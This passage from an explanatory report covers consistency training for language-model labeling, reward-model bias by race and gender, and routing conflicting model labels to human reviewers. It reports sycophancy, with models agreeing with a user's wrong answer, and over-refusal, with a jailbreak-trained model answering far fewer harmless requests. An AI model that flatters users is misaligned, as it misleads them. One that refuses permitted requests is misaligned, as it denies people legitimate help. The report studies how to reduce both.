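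These results don't show whether the trained models still change their answers when they should, because all three versions of a question have the same correct answer. To find out, a tester would have to change a number or add a "not" and see whether the model's answer changed.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models to ignore irrelevant cues. To reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion, they recorded a model's response to an ordinary question, added a sentence to the question in which the user favored a wrong answer, and trained the model to give the same response as before. The table shows results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

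| Model | Avoided the user's wrong answer, before | After | Accuracy without a suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

A second method, which trained the model to produce matching internal activations instead of matching answers, worked about equally well. Training each model on its own answers mattered. When Gemini learned from answers by the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell to 66.4%.

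The method needs no reference labels, so it also preserves the errors the model makes without the cue. If the model misreads "prolonged" in a record without the cue, training will make it misread the word in every version of that record.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much. They describe the effect on instruction-following as small, but one of their results is worrying. When they used the same method to make Gemini refuse disguised harmful requests, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test where the harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The model had become worse at distinguishing disguised harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix this.

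### Training on changes that should and shouldn't matter

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues, mostly from Meta, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. A separate model sorted the pairs by whether the answer should change between the two prompts. The answer should stay the same in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and change in 379, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Either was acceptable in the other 466.

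In one experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring the answers, made the small model Qwen3-4B more helpful but increased the differences between groups. The reward model contributed to this increase. It scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a black person in 69% of comparisons, and higher for a man than for a woman in 74%.

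The most successful method compares answers under the same prompt. It changes the gendered words in answers written for a man, then scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her. If the average scores differ, training reduces the gap. Three judge models rated the resulting answers as the most even-handed of any method tested, and the model kept most of its gain in helpfulness. No method reduced the differences to their level before reinforcement learning. The judges' scores are also noisy, with an average kappa between pairs of judges below 0.4.

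The researchers also trained on a mixture of pairs whose answers should change and pairs whose answers should not, applying the new method only to the second kind, to see whether the model still responded to relevant differences. When answers should change, the quality of written answers stayed close to its starting level with the new method but fell with ordinary training. But on multiple-choice questions where groups should be treated differently, the new method was less accurate than ordinary training. It also ended with the same gap between groups on yes-or-no decisions. These results are discouraging for labeling, which is more like choosing from fixed options than writing advice.

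The design is still worth copying. The water company could train a model on pairs of records that differ only in the unit number and on pairs where one record adds an injury, then test it on new pairs of both kinds. Training on the first kind alone would reward the model for ignoring the record.

### Sending difficult cases to people

The company can also let a person decide when the model's labels contradict each other or change between wordings. In the invented audit, two wordings gave different severity labels for 380 of the 10,000 incidents. Each wording labeled about 200 incidents "serious", and 110 incidents got that label from both. Having a person check the 380 disagreements and these 110 incidents at $20 each would cost $9,800, plus the price of a second model call for every incident. Checking all 10,000 incidents would cost $200,000.

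Checking the flips is worthwhile even where neither label is "serious". If an incident has only one right severity, at least one of the two labels in a flip is wrong. At $100 per wrong priority, picking one at random costs at least $50 on average, while a check costs $20.

The flags miss errors that occur under both wordings. If the model labels the same 20 serious incidents harmless both times, none are flagged, and at $2,000 each the company loses $40,000. Checking a random sample of the matching labels can show roughly how common such errors are, but it won't find most of them.

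The $20 per incident may also be too low. Language models disagree most about the texts that divide people, so reviewers will get an unusually hard set of cases. Two reviewers, plus a third to settle their disagreements, would cost up to $60 per incident. As in the audit, the reviewers should not see the model's labels.

A better model may not shorten the queue much. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separated errors specific to a model from errors caused by ambiguity in the task. The rate of errors from ambiguity differed by less than one percentage point between an older and a newer model on each of four tasks. Better prompts also had little effect on these errors, though they reduced the model-specific ones.

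A clearer codebook would help more, provided that people decide what it should mean. If a model rewrites the codebook, models can agree more with each other without getting closer to human judgments. Once the company has replaced "prolonged" with a number of hours, code can compare that number with the duration field, and nobody has to review incidents for that question again.
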